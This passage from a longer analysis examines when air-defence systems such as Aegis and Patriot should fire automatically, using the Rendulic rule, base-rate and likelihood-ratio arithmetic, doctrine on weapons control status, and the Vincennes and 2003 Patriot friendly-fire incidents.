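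The thesis also considers a "moral pause" in which a crew's survival would take priority over distinguishing civilians, and argues that commanders would need to decide on its triggers and rehearse them in advance. Such a pause would go further than the law allows. Danger reduces the checks that a crew can feasibly make, but the crew still has a duty to make those it can.

Montgomery uses the Rendulic rule to explain how courts should judge such a crew. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate the far north of Norway and force out its population because he expected a Soviet advance, which never came. After the war an American tribunal acquitted him on this charge because it judged the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", according to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making*. Under the resulting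 rule, courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided, and expect them to have taken all feasible steps to obtain it. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) applies the rule to air warfare, where commanders often act on data that later prove outdated or false.

Montgomery argues that machines change what information counts as reasonably available. Suppose Aegis correctly shows an aircraft climbing away from the ship, but the captain relies on a shouted report that it is diving. If the captain could have read the display at a glance, the mistake is harder to excuse. AI that sorts through sensor data quickly would raise the standard further, which Montgomery believes could help forces comply with the law.

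The rule gives less protection to a captain who simply trusts the machine. A book on the case from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, questions whether Rendulic believed the destruction was necessary, and concludes that a commander's judgement must have been objectively reasonable, not merely honest. A captain who let Aegis fire would therefore need good grounds for thinking that it could tell an airliner from a missile in those waters.

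### What would make the machine trustworthy

Montgomery sets conditions for that kind of confidence. The machine must be predictable, its operators must be able to see how it works and trace its decisions, and everyone must know who is accountable for those decisions.

Aegis can surprise its crew even though it follows if-then rules, called doctrine statements, according to a 1987 article by the engineer John Gersh that Montgomery cites. One statement may label a contact hostile, and another may order the ship to engage anything with that label, so a small error in the first can lead to a launch under the second. The order in which the computer checks the statements and how it settles conflicts between them can also produce unintended results.

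The number of statements makes the machine harder to understand. Michael Lindemann, who worked at a Navy weapons centre, wrote in reply to Gersh that a ship might have up to 75 statements active at once, and that a commander had no simple way to understand what they would do together. An officer could not trace a decision through that many rules in the seconds before a launch. Montgomery thinks people may trust software that learns from data even less.

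Montgomery describes an experiment in which people judged a robot and a human who each had to choose whether to sacrifice one life to save several. They expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than the human when it did not. The public may therefore judge an automatic shot by different standards from one that a captain ordered. Montgomery wants the government to tell commanders in advance when they will have to answer for the machine's actions. Montgomery also points out that no individual was held to account for the Vincennes or Patriot shootdowns. This weakens one argument for operator approval, that it secures accountability, because a person did approve the Vincennes's shot.

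### How well the case stands up

Montgomery's account of why Aegis crews distrust automatic fire is based on very few interviews. The thesis names only one officer, a former air-defence instructor, and does not say how many others took part. The interviewees' views may not be typical of the fleet.

More recent interviews suggest that the distrust is real and partly justified. In Ziezulewicz (2025), *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, a former destroyer captain describes false tracks that appear to approach the ship at 780 knots, faster than sound, and then vanish. Crews dismiss such tracks so often that they could dismiss a real missile by mistake. The radar system or the crew can also swap the tracks of an enemy drone and a friendly jet when both are at the same bearing and range. The captain also says that ships' systems regularly go down.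 The interviews still cover only a handful of officers, most of them anonymous, but their complaints are specific and fit what Filipoff reports about radar.

The radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders cannot check Aegis against Montgomery's own standard of predictability, but the public evidence is not reassuring. After Houthi missile attacks on American ships in the Red Sea in 2016, a Navy warfare centre said that its best knowledge of how local conditions affect the system had until then come from simulations and from exercises off Virginia and Southern California. According to Filipoff, the Navy launched fewer than 50 targets capable of supersonic sea-skimming flight in the ten years after 2005, so it had rarely practised against the kind of attack for which the case for automatic fire is strongest. The Navy has learned much more about the Red Sea from the fighting since 2023,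 but little about supersonic salvos in the South China Sea.

Even a small error rate could also produce a mistaken shot over many peacetime patrols. The Strategy Bridge's *Guiding the Unknown* compares a weapon that misreads its data with the automated trading that helped cause a sudden stock-market crash. The market soon recovered most of its losses, but nobody can reverse the destruction of an airliner, and a war that begins by accident may be hard to stop.

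Supporters of automatic fire have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Their argument about time does not depend on the interviews. The Navy, unlike its critics, knows the radar's error rate, and could allow automatic fire only where tests show that the rate is low enough. Losing a destroyer and much of its crew could also start a war. Keeping a person in charge of firing does not prevent mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter after what Defense-Aerospace, in *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, calls misidentification under pressure.

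Their best answer is that the contacts which leave the least time are often the easiest to identify, since no airliner flies ten metres above the sea at three times the speed of sound. An officer told Ziezulewicz that in the Red Sea a missile from Yemen was easy to recognise, but drones "just act like airplanes". A crew could therefore write an Auto-Special statement that fires only at very fast, very low contacts heading for the ship, and require human approval for slower ones. In the calculation above, a crew facing a missile at 306 metres per second could take 20 seconds to decide and still intercept it about 18 km away, and most drones are slower than that missile.

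A narrow rule of this kind would considerably reduce the danger to airliners but not remove all risk. The rule relies on the radar measuring speed and height correctly, and in 2003 Patriot labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. A false track could also trigger a launch. The interceptor would probably hit nothing, but a launch beside Fiery Cross Reef might itself look like an attack.

Someone also has to turn the key that allows automatic fire before the missile appears. The officers Montgomery interviewed suggested that a captain would allow it only if the ship and its crew were in mortal danger. Against a supersonic missile from the reef, a captain who waited to be sure of the danger would use up most of the 22 seconds.

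## The case for changing the machine's authority with the threat

A fleet could spare its captains that decision by making it beforehand. Orders for the South China Sea might require a ship to let Aegis fire by itself whenever the ship comes within a set distance of Fiery Cross Reef or another ship reports a launch, and to withdraw the permission once the danger has passed. One doctrine could then cover both peace and war, with a fixed rule for changing the machine's authority as the threat changes. Crews would learn the rule before they sailed.

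The argument for this view is mostly arithmetic. A machine with a constant error rate can be right about nearly every alarm in one setting and wrong about most of them in another.

### Why the same alarm deserves different trust

In 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft), according to the Defense Science Board (2005). Patriot's error rates are not public, so the ones used here are invented. Suppose the machine detects 99 percent of missiles and wrongly labels 0.1 percent of friendly flights as hostile. It would then raise about 9 true alarms and 41 false ones. Only about 18 percent of its alarms would be real, even though it would label 999 of every 1,000 friendly flights correctly.

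In another invented case, the same machine faces a concentrated raid of 90 missiles while 100 friendly aircraft are in the air.

| | Missiles | Friendly flights | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |
| Invented raid | 90 | 100 | 89.1 | 0.1 | Over 99% |

In the first setting, an operator has good reason to check every alarm, because four out of five are false. In the second, checking would rarely find a mistake and would take time the crew needs for the other missiles. Trust that is well calibrated in one setting would be badly calibrated in the other, even though the machine is the same.

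The invented rates may overstate Patriot's errors, since it fired at two friendly aircraft in Iraq, not 41. But people may have caught other false labels before anyone fired, and outsiders do not know how many. Counting each sortie as one contact also understates the opportunities for error. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If each chance carried a separate 0.1 percent risk of a false label, a million of them would produce 1,000 false alarms. The true figure would be lower, since a battery that has identified an aircraft correctly will probably keep doing so.

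The board reached a similar conclusion without the invented rates. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. The board found that this approach would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

Iraq also shows that the outbreak of war is a poor signal for giving the machine more authority. The invasion was a full-scale war, but almost everything in the sky was friendly, much as in peacetime. The Nitze was legally at peace when several supersonic missiles approached it simultaneously. A doctrine of this kind should therefore depend on what crews are likely to see on radar, whether or not they are legally at war.

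### How strong the evidence must be before firing

The right response to an alarm also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let π be the base rate, W the harm from a wrong shot, and M the harm from a missed threat, meaning the loss that a shot would have prevented.

The likelihood ratio, L, measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more likely the evidence is if the contact is hostile than if it is friendly. For example, suppose enemy missiles never answer an IFF query and friendly aircraft fail to answer one time in ten. Silence is then ten times more likely from a missile, so L is 10.

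Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile once the crew has seen the evidence. If the crew fires, its expected loss is (1 − p)W. If it holds fire, its expected loss is pM. Firing is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, or in other words when

p / (1 − p) > W / M

The left side is the odds that the contact is hostile. By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the odds before the crew saw the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

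p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π)

Putting the two together gives the firing rule:

L > [(1 − π) / π] × [W / M]

If mistaking a friend for an enemy and mistaking an enemy for a friend are equally bad, and one contact in 10,000 is hostile, then an enemy must be at least 9,999 times as likely as a friend to produce the evidence before it justifies treating a contact as hostile. Evidence that an enemy is only slightly more likely to produce is enough when half of all contacts are hostile.

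| Share of contacts that are hostile | L needed if both mistakes cost the same | L needed if a wrong shot costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| 9 in 41,009 (Iraq, 2003) | 4,556 | 45,556 |
| 90 in 190 (invented raid) | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 10 |

An alarm from the hypothetical machine has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. That is more than enough in the raid, but in Iraq it is too low by a factor of about 4.6, even if the two kinds of error are equally bad. A crew there would have needed more evidence, such as a track from a second radar that did not share the first one's errors.

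A force that knows its machine's error rates can also calculate when it should switch. If a wrong shot is as bad as a missed missile, the invented machine's alarms justify a shot by themselves once there is at least one missile for every 990 friendly contacts. If a wrong shot is ten times as bad, there must be at least one for every 99. Patriot's three sets of identification points, for peacetime, transition and war, are a rough version of the same idea.

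Although the formula is exact, its inputs are guesses. Nobody can know the base rate of missile attacks from a reef where none has ever been launched. A wrong shot or the loss of a destroyer might start a war, and there is no agreed way to measure the harm of either. Evidence is also often weaker than it looks. The Defense Science Board found that the secure form of IFF performed very poorly in Iraq, so an aircraft's failure to respond there was weak evidence that it was hostile.

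The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. A crew facing a slow drone can wait and collect more evidence, but each second of delay against a Mach 3 missile brings the interception about 500 metres closer to the ship. No watch officer could work through all this during an attack, so the formula is more useful to a planning staff, which has weeks to argue about the inputs before it sets the rules.

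### How commanders give and withdraw authority

Armed forces already have several ways to adjust what a weapon may do, most of which they devised for human crews.

The best known is weapons control status, which governs fighter pilots as well as batteries like Patriot. From least to most restrictive, its settings are "free", "tight", which permits fire only at targets identified as hostile, and "hold". American commanders can set one status for missile threats and another for aircraft, and can vary it by weapon and block of airspace. A battery might therefore be free to fire at ballistic missiles but need permission to fire at any aircraft.

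A doctrine that changes the machine's authority has to specify both the status, which determines what a unit may shoot at, and the engagement mode, which determines whether a person or the machine fires. Even then, the status offers little protection against a false label, because under "weapons tight" a unit may fire at a friendly jet that the machine has labelled as a missile. Kahn and colleagues list weapons control orders among the measures that American forces use to prevent friendly fire, and note that Patriot's accidents in 2003 happened despite them.

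Engagement zones can reduce this danger. Commanders reserve some airspace for surface-to-air missiles and some for fighters, and mix the two only when they are very confident of where their own aircraft are. If friendly pilots stay out of a missile zone, a larger share of the contacts inside it will be hostile, so operators have more reason to trust the same alarm.

This can work in peacetime too. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper, describes the prohibited airspace over two American ballistic-missile submarine bases, Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington State. With fewer aircraft flying low over the bases, guards can more easily pick out one that might be hostile. After Iraq, the Defense Science Board similarly recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

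Commanders can also limit authority by type of target. Under American doctrine, the smallest short-range units may be authorized to engage cruise missiles and drones, and a missile battery may be authorized to engage ballistic missiles, but a sector commander or someone higher normally decides whether to engage an enemy aircraft. Crews should normally be free to engage cruise and ballistic missiles as soon as they detect them, because these have distinctive flight paths and leave little time. The firing rule also supports this, since a missile-like flight path is strong evidence of an attack and delay is dangerous.

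Limits on time, area and ammunition reduce the harm if the setting is wrong. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the harm it can do, when it fails, before someone stops it, and compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one target, but if both had the same fault in their target recognition, the Harpy would have far more opportunity to find a wrong target. An autonomous drone carrying several missiles could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. By the same logic, a captain might allow Aegis to fire by itself for ten minutes, in one direction, with no more than four interceptors.

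Finally, commanders can hand decisions to lower ranks. Under what American doctrine calls centralised control, a battery must ask its superiors for permission to engage each target. Under decentralised control, it engages on its own while its superiors watch and step in when necessary. Commanders centralise control to protect friendly aircraft, and decentralise it to make it more likely that hostile aircraft are engaged as soon as they come within range. These arrangements closely resemble operator approval and operator supervision, except that a human crew takes the machine's place, so supporters of variable authority can fairly say they are extending an old practice.

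However, Scharre points out that people make mistakes in different ways, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at once, whereas identical machines may. If one order switched every battery in a theatre to automatic fire, a single software fault could endanger friendly aircraft everywhere. Commanders would do better to switch one sector at a time, where the threat requires it.

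### Who may order a change, and on what warning

In an American theatre of operations, the overall commander appoints an area air defence commander, who sets the weapons control status and may delegate that power to regional and sector commanders, or lower. The U.S. Air Force says such powers should be delegated to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement and the area's defence plan allow.

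The area commander also declares one of three warning conditions. White means an attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or under way. Regional and sector commanders may declare a higher condition for their own areas, but not a lower one. Signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as a burst of jamming or cyberattacks, can justify moving from a peacetime to a combat footing.

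But under American doctrine, a change in the warning condition only prompts commanders to consider whether to alter the weapons control status, the readiness of crews or the position of units. No particular action should follow automatically. Commanders may therefore have to decide in the first confused minutes of an attack. Supporters of variable authority would settle part of that decision in advance. For example, a standing order might allow ships in the affected sector to let Aegis fire by itself at supersonic contacts under condition red.

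The link between the threat level and the machine's authority is loose for a reason, since warnings can be false. A fixed link would also give the enemy some control over the machine. The enemy could fake preparations for an attack to provoke a switch to automatic fire when many friendly aircraft were flying, or it could attack in a way that stayed just below the trigger. A force would have to keep its triggers secret and require more than one kind of evidence for the most dangerous changes.

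These details come from an edition of the joint guidance that the armed forces replaced in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. Some wording may have changed, but the Air Force's 2025 paper still describes warning conditions, weapons control status and direct orders to fire or stop as the three main tools.

### An attack before the switch

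A rule that changes the machine's authority only after a warning fails if the missile comes first. A ship 12 nautical miles from Fiery Cross Reef has about 22 seconds to react, which is too short to consult a sector commander. Bases in the United States could have a similar problem. Unless the country has activated a war plan, their commanders work under peacetime rules on the use of force and may have to coordinate with local, state and federal agencies. The Air Force's paper warns that this could delay a response if nobody has planned for it.

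One answer is to change the setting according to the ship's location rather than in response to a warning, so that the new setting is already in place when the ship nears the reef. But this allows automatic fire exactly where a mistaken launch would be most dangerous. Scharre similarly worries that sending armed autonomous drones on patrol in a crisis could amount to letting a machine decide whether to start the fighting. A ship's defences are less provocative, since they fire only at what approaches and a person can stop them, but the crew would have very little time to do so.

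A better answer is to keep a small amount of automatic authority always on, using the narrow rule for very fast, very low contacts heading for the ship. Near the reef, the crew could tighten the rule to cover only contacts that exceed twice the speed of sound and approach from the reef's direction. The 780-knot false tracks that a former destroyer captain described would be too slow to qualify.

The firing rule shows how good such a filter would have to be. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it catches 99 percent of the missiles it is meant for and wrongly flags one harmless contact in a million. Its alarms would have a likelihood ratio of 990,000. If one contact in 10,000 were hostile, an alarm would justify automatic fire even if a wrong shot were about 99 times as bad as a missed missile. But on a quiet patrol the base rate could be far lower. At one hostile contact in a million,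 the filter would narrowly fail the test if the two errors were equally bad. Permanent automatic fire is therefore easier to defend beside a reef with supersonic missiles on it than in the middle of the Atlantic, and the Navy would need to show an extremely low error rate in either place.

In Iraq, Patriot was already restricted to stopping ballistic missiles and defending itself against missiles that home in on radars. It had no general task of shooting down aircraft. It still fired at two friendly aircraft, having classified one as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Restricting a machine to missiles protects pilots and passengers only if the machine can reliably tell a missile from an aircraft. Iraq is a warning against assuming that it can, so tests should measure that ability directly, in the kind of traffic the crew will face.

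### Slowness to switch back

Forces may find it easier to give the machine authority than to take it away. Commanders can tell when an attack has begun, but they can't be sure that the last missile has come. A commander who restores human approval too early may lose a ship, while one who leaves the machine on automatic will usually suffer no consequences. Lower commanders may also raise a warning but not reduce it. If doctrine tied the machine's authority to the warning, they could extend that authority themselves but would have to wait for a superior to withdraw it.

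According to Montgomery, after Patriot first shot down a friendly aircraft in Iraq, the Army opened an investigation but kept the system under operator supervision, because the threat had not changed and the Army thought another such accident unlikely. Patriot then shot down a second friendly aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew almost 1,400 sorties a day, so a machine that falsely labelled 0.1 percent of them as missiles would raise about 1.4 false alarms a day. Real missiles came about once every three days. If operators delayed and left a battery on automatic overnight after a raid, it would be more likely to raise a false alarm than a true one.

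An expiry time would help. If the machine's authority lapsed after ten minutes unless a commander renewed it, the chance of a false alarm in each period would be only about 1 percent in Iraq's traffic. Commanders would have to justify keeping the machine on automatic, and if they forgot to renew its authority, it would return to the safer peacetime setting.

A permission that expires creates its own risk, because a second wave might arrive just as it runs out. The crew would need a warning beforehand, a quick way to renew the permission, and instructions for what to do if it lost contact with its superiors. Under American doctrine, a unit that has lost all communications takes over responsibility for its own fire and follows the last orders it received. A Patriot battery can be "very much alone", as the Defense Science Board put it, and even the link to its battalion was sometimes weak in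 Iraq. If its last order allowed automatic fire, it could keep that setting long after the raid was over. But if the permission lapsed when the link went down, an enemy could stop automatic fire by jamming the radio. The best compromise is probably to let the crew renew a narrow permission to fire automatically at missiles, while any wider permission lapses.

### Crews unsure which setting is active

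Each additional setting is another thing for a crew to get wrong. Patriot's original design had three weapons control statuses, two engagement modes and three sets of identification points, which makes 18 combinations even without separate rules for different blocks of airspace. Some of the names are also easy to confuse. Under "weapons hold", a unit may still fire in self-defence, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if possible, to prevent missiles already in flight from hitting their targets.

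American forces generally announce the weapons control status by voice or text chat, not over the data links that connect their weapons. Someone at the battery presumably has to hear the message, understand it and change the machine's settings. A crew that gets the message but doesn't change the settings may believe it is at "weapons hold" while the machine is still set to fire.

A misunderstanding of this kind contributed to one of the Patriot accidents. The launchers were on standby as a safeguard, and an officer ordered them to ready status in preparation, apparently without realising that the system would then fire by itself.

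Scharre describes a comparable failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Someone had left a valve closed in the emergency cooling system, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve. An air-defence crew that needed even one minute to discover its machine's true setting could lose a ship or shoot down an airliner in that time.

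When an American commander temporarily transfers authority, the giver, the receiver and their subordinates must all acknowledge it. Forces could adopt the same simple remedy for every change in the machine's authority, with the crew reading the new setting back from the console rather than from memory. Another simple remedy would be for the display to show in plain words what the machine will do next, such as "will fire without approval at missiles from the north-west", along with the time remaining. Sending the setting over the data link would avoid misheard messages, but would give hackers a valuable target.

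The most useful remedy is to have fewer settings. A ship might need only two, one that allows automatic fire at a narrow class of missiles and another that widens the class during a confirmed raid. Two settings would match the base rate less closely than many would, so the machine would sometimes have slightly too much or too little authority. But the advantage of having more settings disappears if the crew is wrong about which one is active. A force that cannot keep its crews sure of the setting would be safer with one narrow permission that never changes.

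## What happened when crews overruled or followed the machine

Each view of doctrine implies a different pattern of mistakes in combat. If people should approve every shot, the worst mistakes ought to come when a machine fires by itself or a crew accepts its label without checking. If crews should rely on the machine, as Montgomery argues for attacks that leave only seconds, the worst mistakes ought to come when people under pressure act against correct data. If the machine's authority should vary with the threat, mistakes ought to be most common when its setting does not suit the traffic on the radar. The public records of the shootdowns by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988 and by Patriot batteries in 2003 are detailed enough to test these predictions.

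### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents the findings of the military's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could compare the crew's testimony with Aegis's data tapes, which recorded every track second by second.

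The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly struck the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf, and American captains then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by military and civilian aircraft. Intelligence reports also warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

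The Vincennes opened fire on the gunboats at about 10:13 local time. Four minutes later Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, along an airway that passed over the ship.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | A new track with a civilian IFF code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet, same code | Reported a military IFF code and an F-14 |
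| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Told the flagship the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept sending radio warnings |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles |

The false F-14 identification probably came from the way one sailor used an IFF device. Airliners reply to IFF queries in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The identification supervisor queried the airliner with a separate unit that listens to a fixed area, and left it pointing at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The unit then picked up a Mode II code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it, because atmospheric conditions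 that day were carrying signals unusually far. Aegis's own file on the airliner's track never contained the Mode II code.

The report of a descent is harder to explain, because the tapes show the airliner climbing until the missiles hit. The ship's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so the crew had to check it on small displays at their own consoles. The officer advising the captain on air threats had one directly in front of him and did not look. He later said that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was watching the gunboats and relied on this officer.

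Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that sailors who were sure a fighter was attacking unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered the possibility that a sailor read out the falling range and others heard it as altitude. The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

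The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. In that time a round jammed in one of the ship's guns, and the ship, moving at 30 knots, turned so hard to aim the other gun that books and equipment fell from the consoles.

The crew still had time to check the altitude. The first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and checking the display takes a few seconds. At 380 knots the airliner covered about two nautical miles in 20 seconds, so even a 20-second delay would have left it about eight miles away. Waiting carried a risk, because Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

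The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft had come from a military airfield during a battle, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe himself had at first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. The crew's mistaken account might have stood if there had been no tapes.

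### What USS Sides made of the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also tracked the airliner, and its captain judged it no threat. He reasoned that the aircraft would not pass close to the Sides, that it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals, that earlier flights had done no harm, and that F-14s were not known for attacking ships. All of these reasons could have applied to a real F-14, so his judgement did not depend on recognising the aircraft as an airliner.

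Two sailors on the Sides correctly identified the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. On the Vincennes, an officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the crew kept treating the aircraft as an F-14.

The Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of stress. But it shows that people without Aegis could reach the right decision from much the same evidence.

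### Whether Aegis would have judged better

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis's data had been his only source of information. This is good evidence for Montgomery's view that people can be the weaker judge. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which overstates what the tapes show. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but an operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another. Iranian military aircraft had also been known to send civilian codes, so the data, though correct, gave the crew reason to doubt the F-14 report but did not prove it wrong.

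If Aegis had been set to fire automatically, its response would have depended on its doctrine statements. A simple statement that labels a contact hostile if it is close, approaching and sending no friendly reply would probably have applied to Iran Air 655. The narrow rule for very fast, very low contacts would not have, because the airliner was flying at 380 knots more than two miles up. The incident therefore supports trusting the machine's measurements more than it supports letting the machine fire on its own.

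The crew also misjudged the odds that an aircraft was hostile. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. Yet Oman's control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February. Crews mainly challenged aircraft they already suspected, which could have made airliners seem rarer than they were.

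With such a low base rate, the airliner's silence was weak evidence that it was a fighter. Fogarty thought its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency, and the ship's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. An airliner might have been nearly as likely as a fighter to stay silent, in which case the likelihood ratio would be not far above one.

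### Patriot's three incidents in 2003

Patriot crews in Iraq had the opposite problem, because the machine's labels were wrong and people acted on them.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working. The battery had no link to its battalion because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf.

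Sources disagree about whether Patriot fired by itself. Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous", which the British findings use to mean that the battery was working without its battalion. A copy of those findings, posted online as *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, states that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had delayed firing, which implies that firing required the crew to act. US Central Command also concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

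The Tornado was most likely shot down in semi-automatic mode, with a person confirming the shot, though two sources suggest otherwise. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe the shootdowns as "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that batteries could "remain" in automatic after the Tornado's loss, which suggests that they were already using it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army. But the two official inquiries describe this particular engagement, and Kahn and colleagues also report that a person confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents.

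FlightGlobal reported that a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16 on 25 March and that the pilot, mistaking the battery for an enemy one, fired at the radar. Nobody was hurt. The battery launched no missiles, so its engagement mode made no difference. The pilot made the final mistake, after the Patriot system had made a friendly aircraft look like a target.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

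In Hawley's fuller account, commanders had put the launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss, to allow a second look before Patriot fired. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so when a battalion officer ordered the launchers to ready, one of them fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker to find the nonexistent missile and found White's jet instead. This account is detailed enough to establish that the batteries were in automatic mode, though human orders still triggered the launch.

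Three groups of operators identified the Navy jet as a missile, but if interference misled both radars, the second report added little confirmation to the first. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also broke standard launch procedures, but the official summary did not explain how they did so or why the batteries made the error.

Hawley's accounts differ on how the interceptor came to hit the jet. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the jet as misclassified. In Hawley's 2017 account, the false track came first and the interceptor found the jet by chance. If the later account is right, a better ability to tell jets from missiles would not have saved White, because the track did not come from a jet.

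| Incident | Setting | What the machine got right or wrong | What people did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Operator approval | Measured height correctly and recorded the civilian code | Reported a descending fighter and fired | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably semi-automatic | Labelled a jet as a radar-homing missile | Accepted the label and fired | 2 |
| F-16, 2003 | Not reported; Patriot did not fire | Targeted a friendly jet | The pilot fired at the battery | 0 |
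| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic for ballistic missiles | Showed a missile that did not exist | Readied the launchers, apparently without meaning to fire | 1 |

The Air Force, which controls when Patriot may engage, responded to White's death by forbidding any launch without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the coalition never found out what harm the restriction might have done.

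### Why Patriot's crews trusted it

Patriot's crews had some reason to trust it. The Defense Science Board counted eight of its nine engagements of ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles did any damage. They were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991, but the board still judged the missile defence "a substantial success".

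The board traced the friendly-fire incidents to several failures. The secure form of IFF had already performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a reliable picture of the sky. The board also faulted Patriot's displays and its largely automatic operation. It warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

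Hawley focuses on why the crews trusted the machine uncritically. According to Hawley, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been no friendly jets. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance was not to use that mode. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 changed attitudes, and crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the machine without question.

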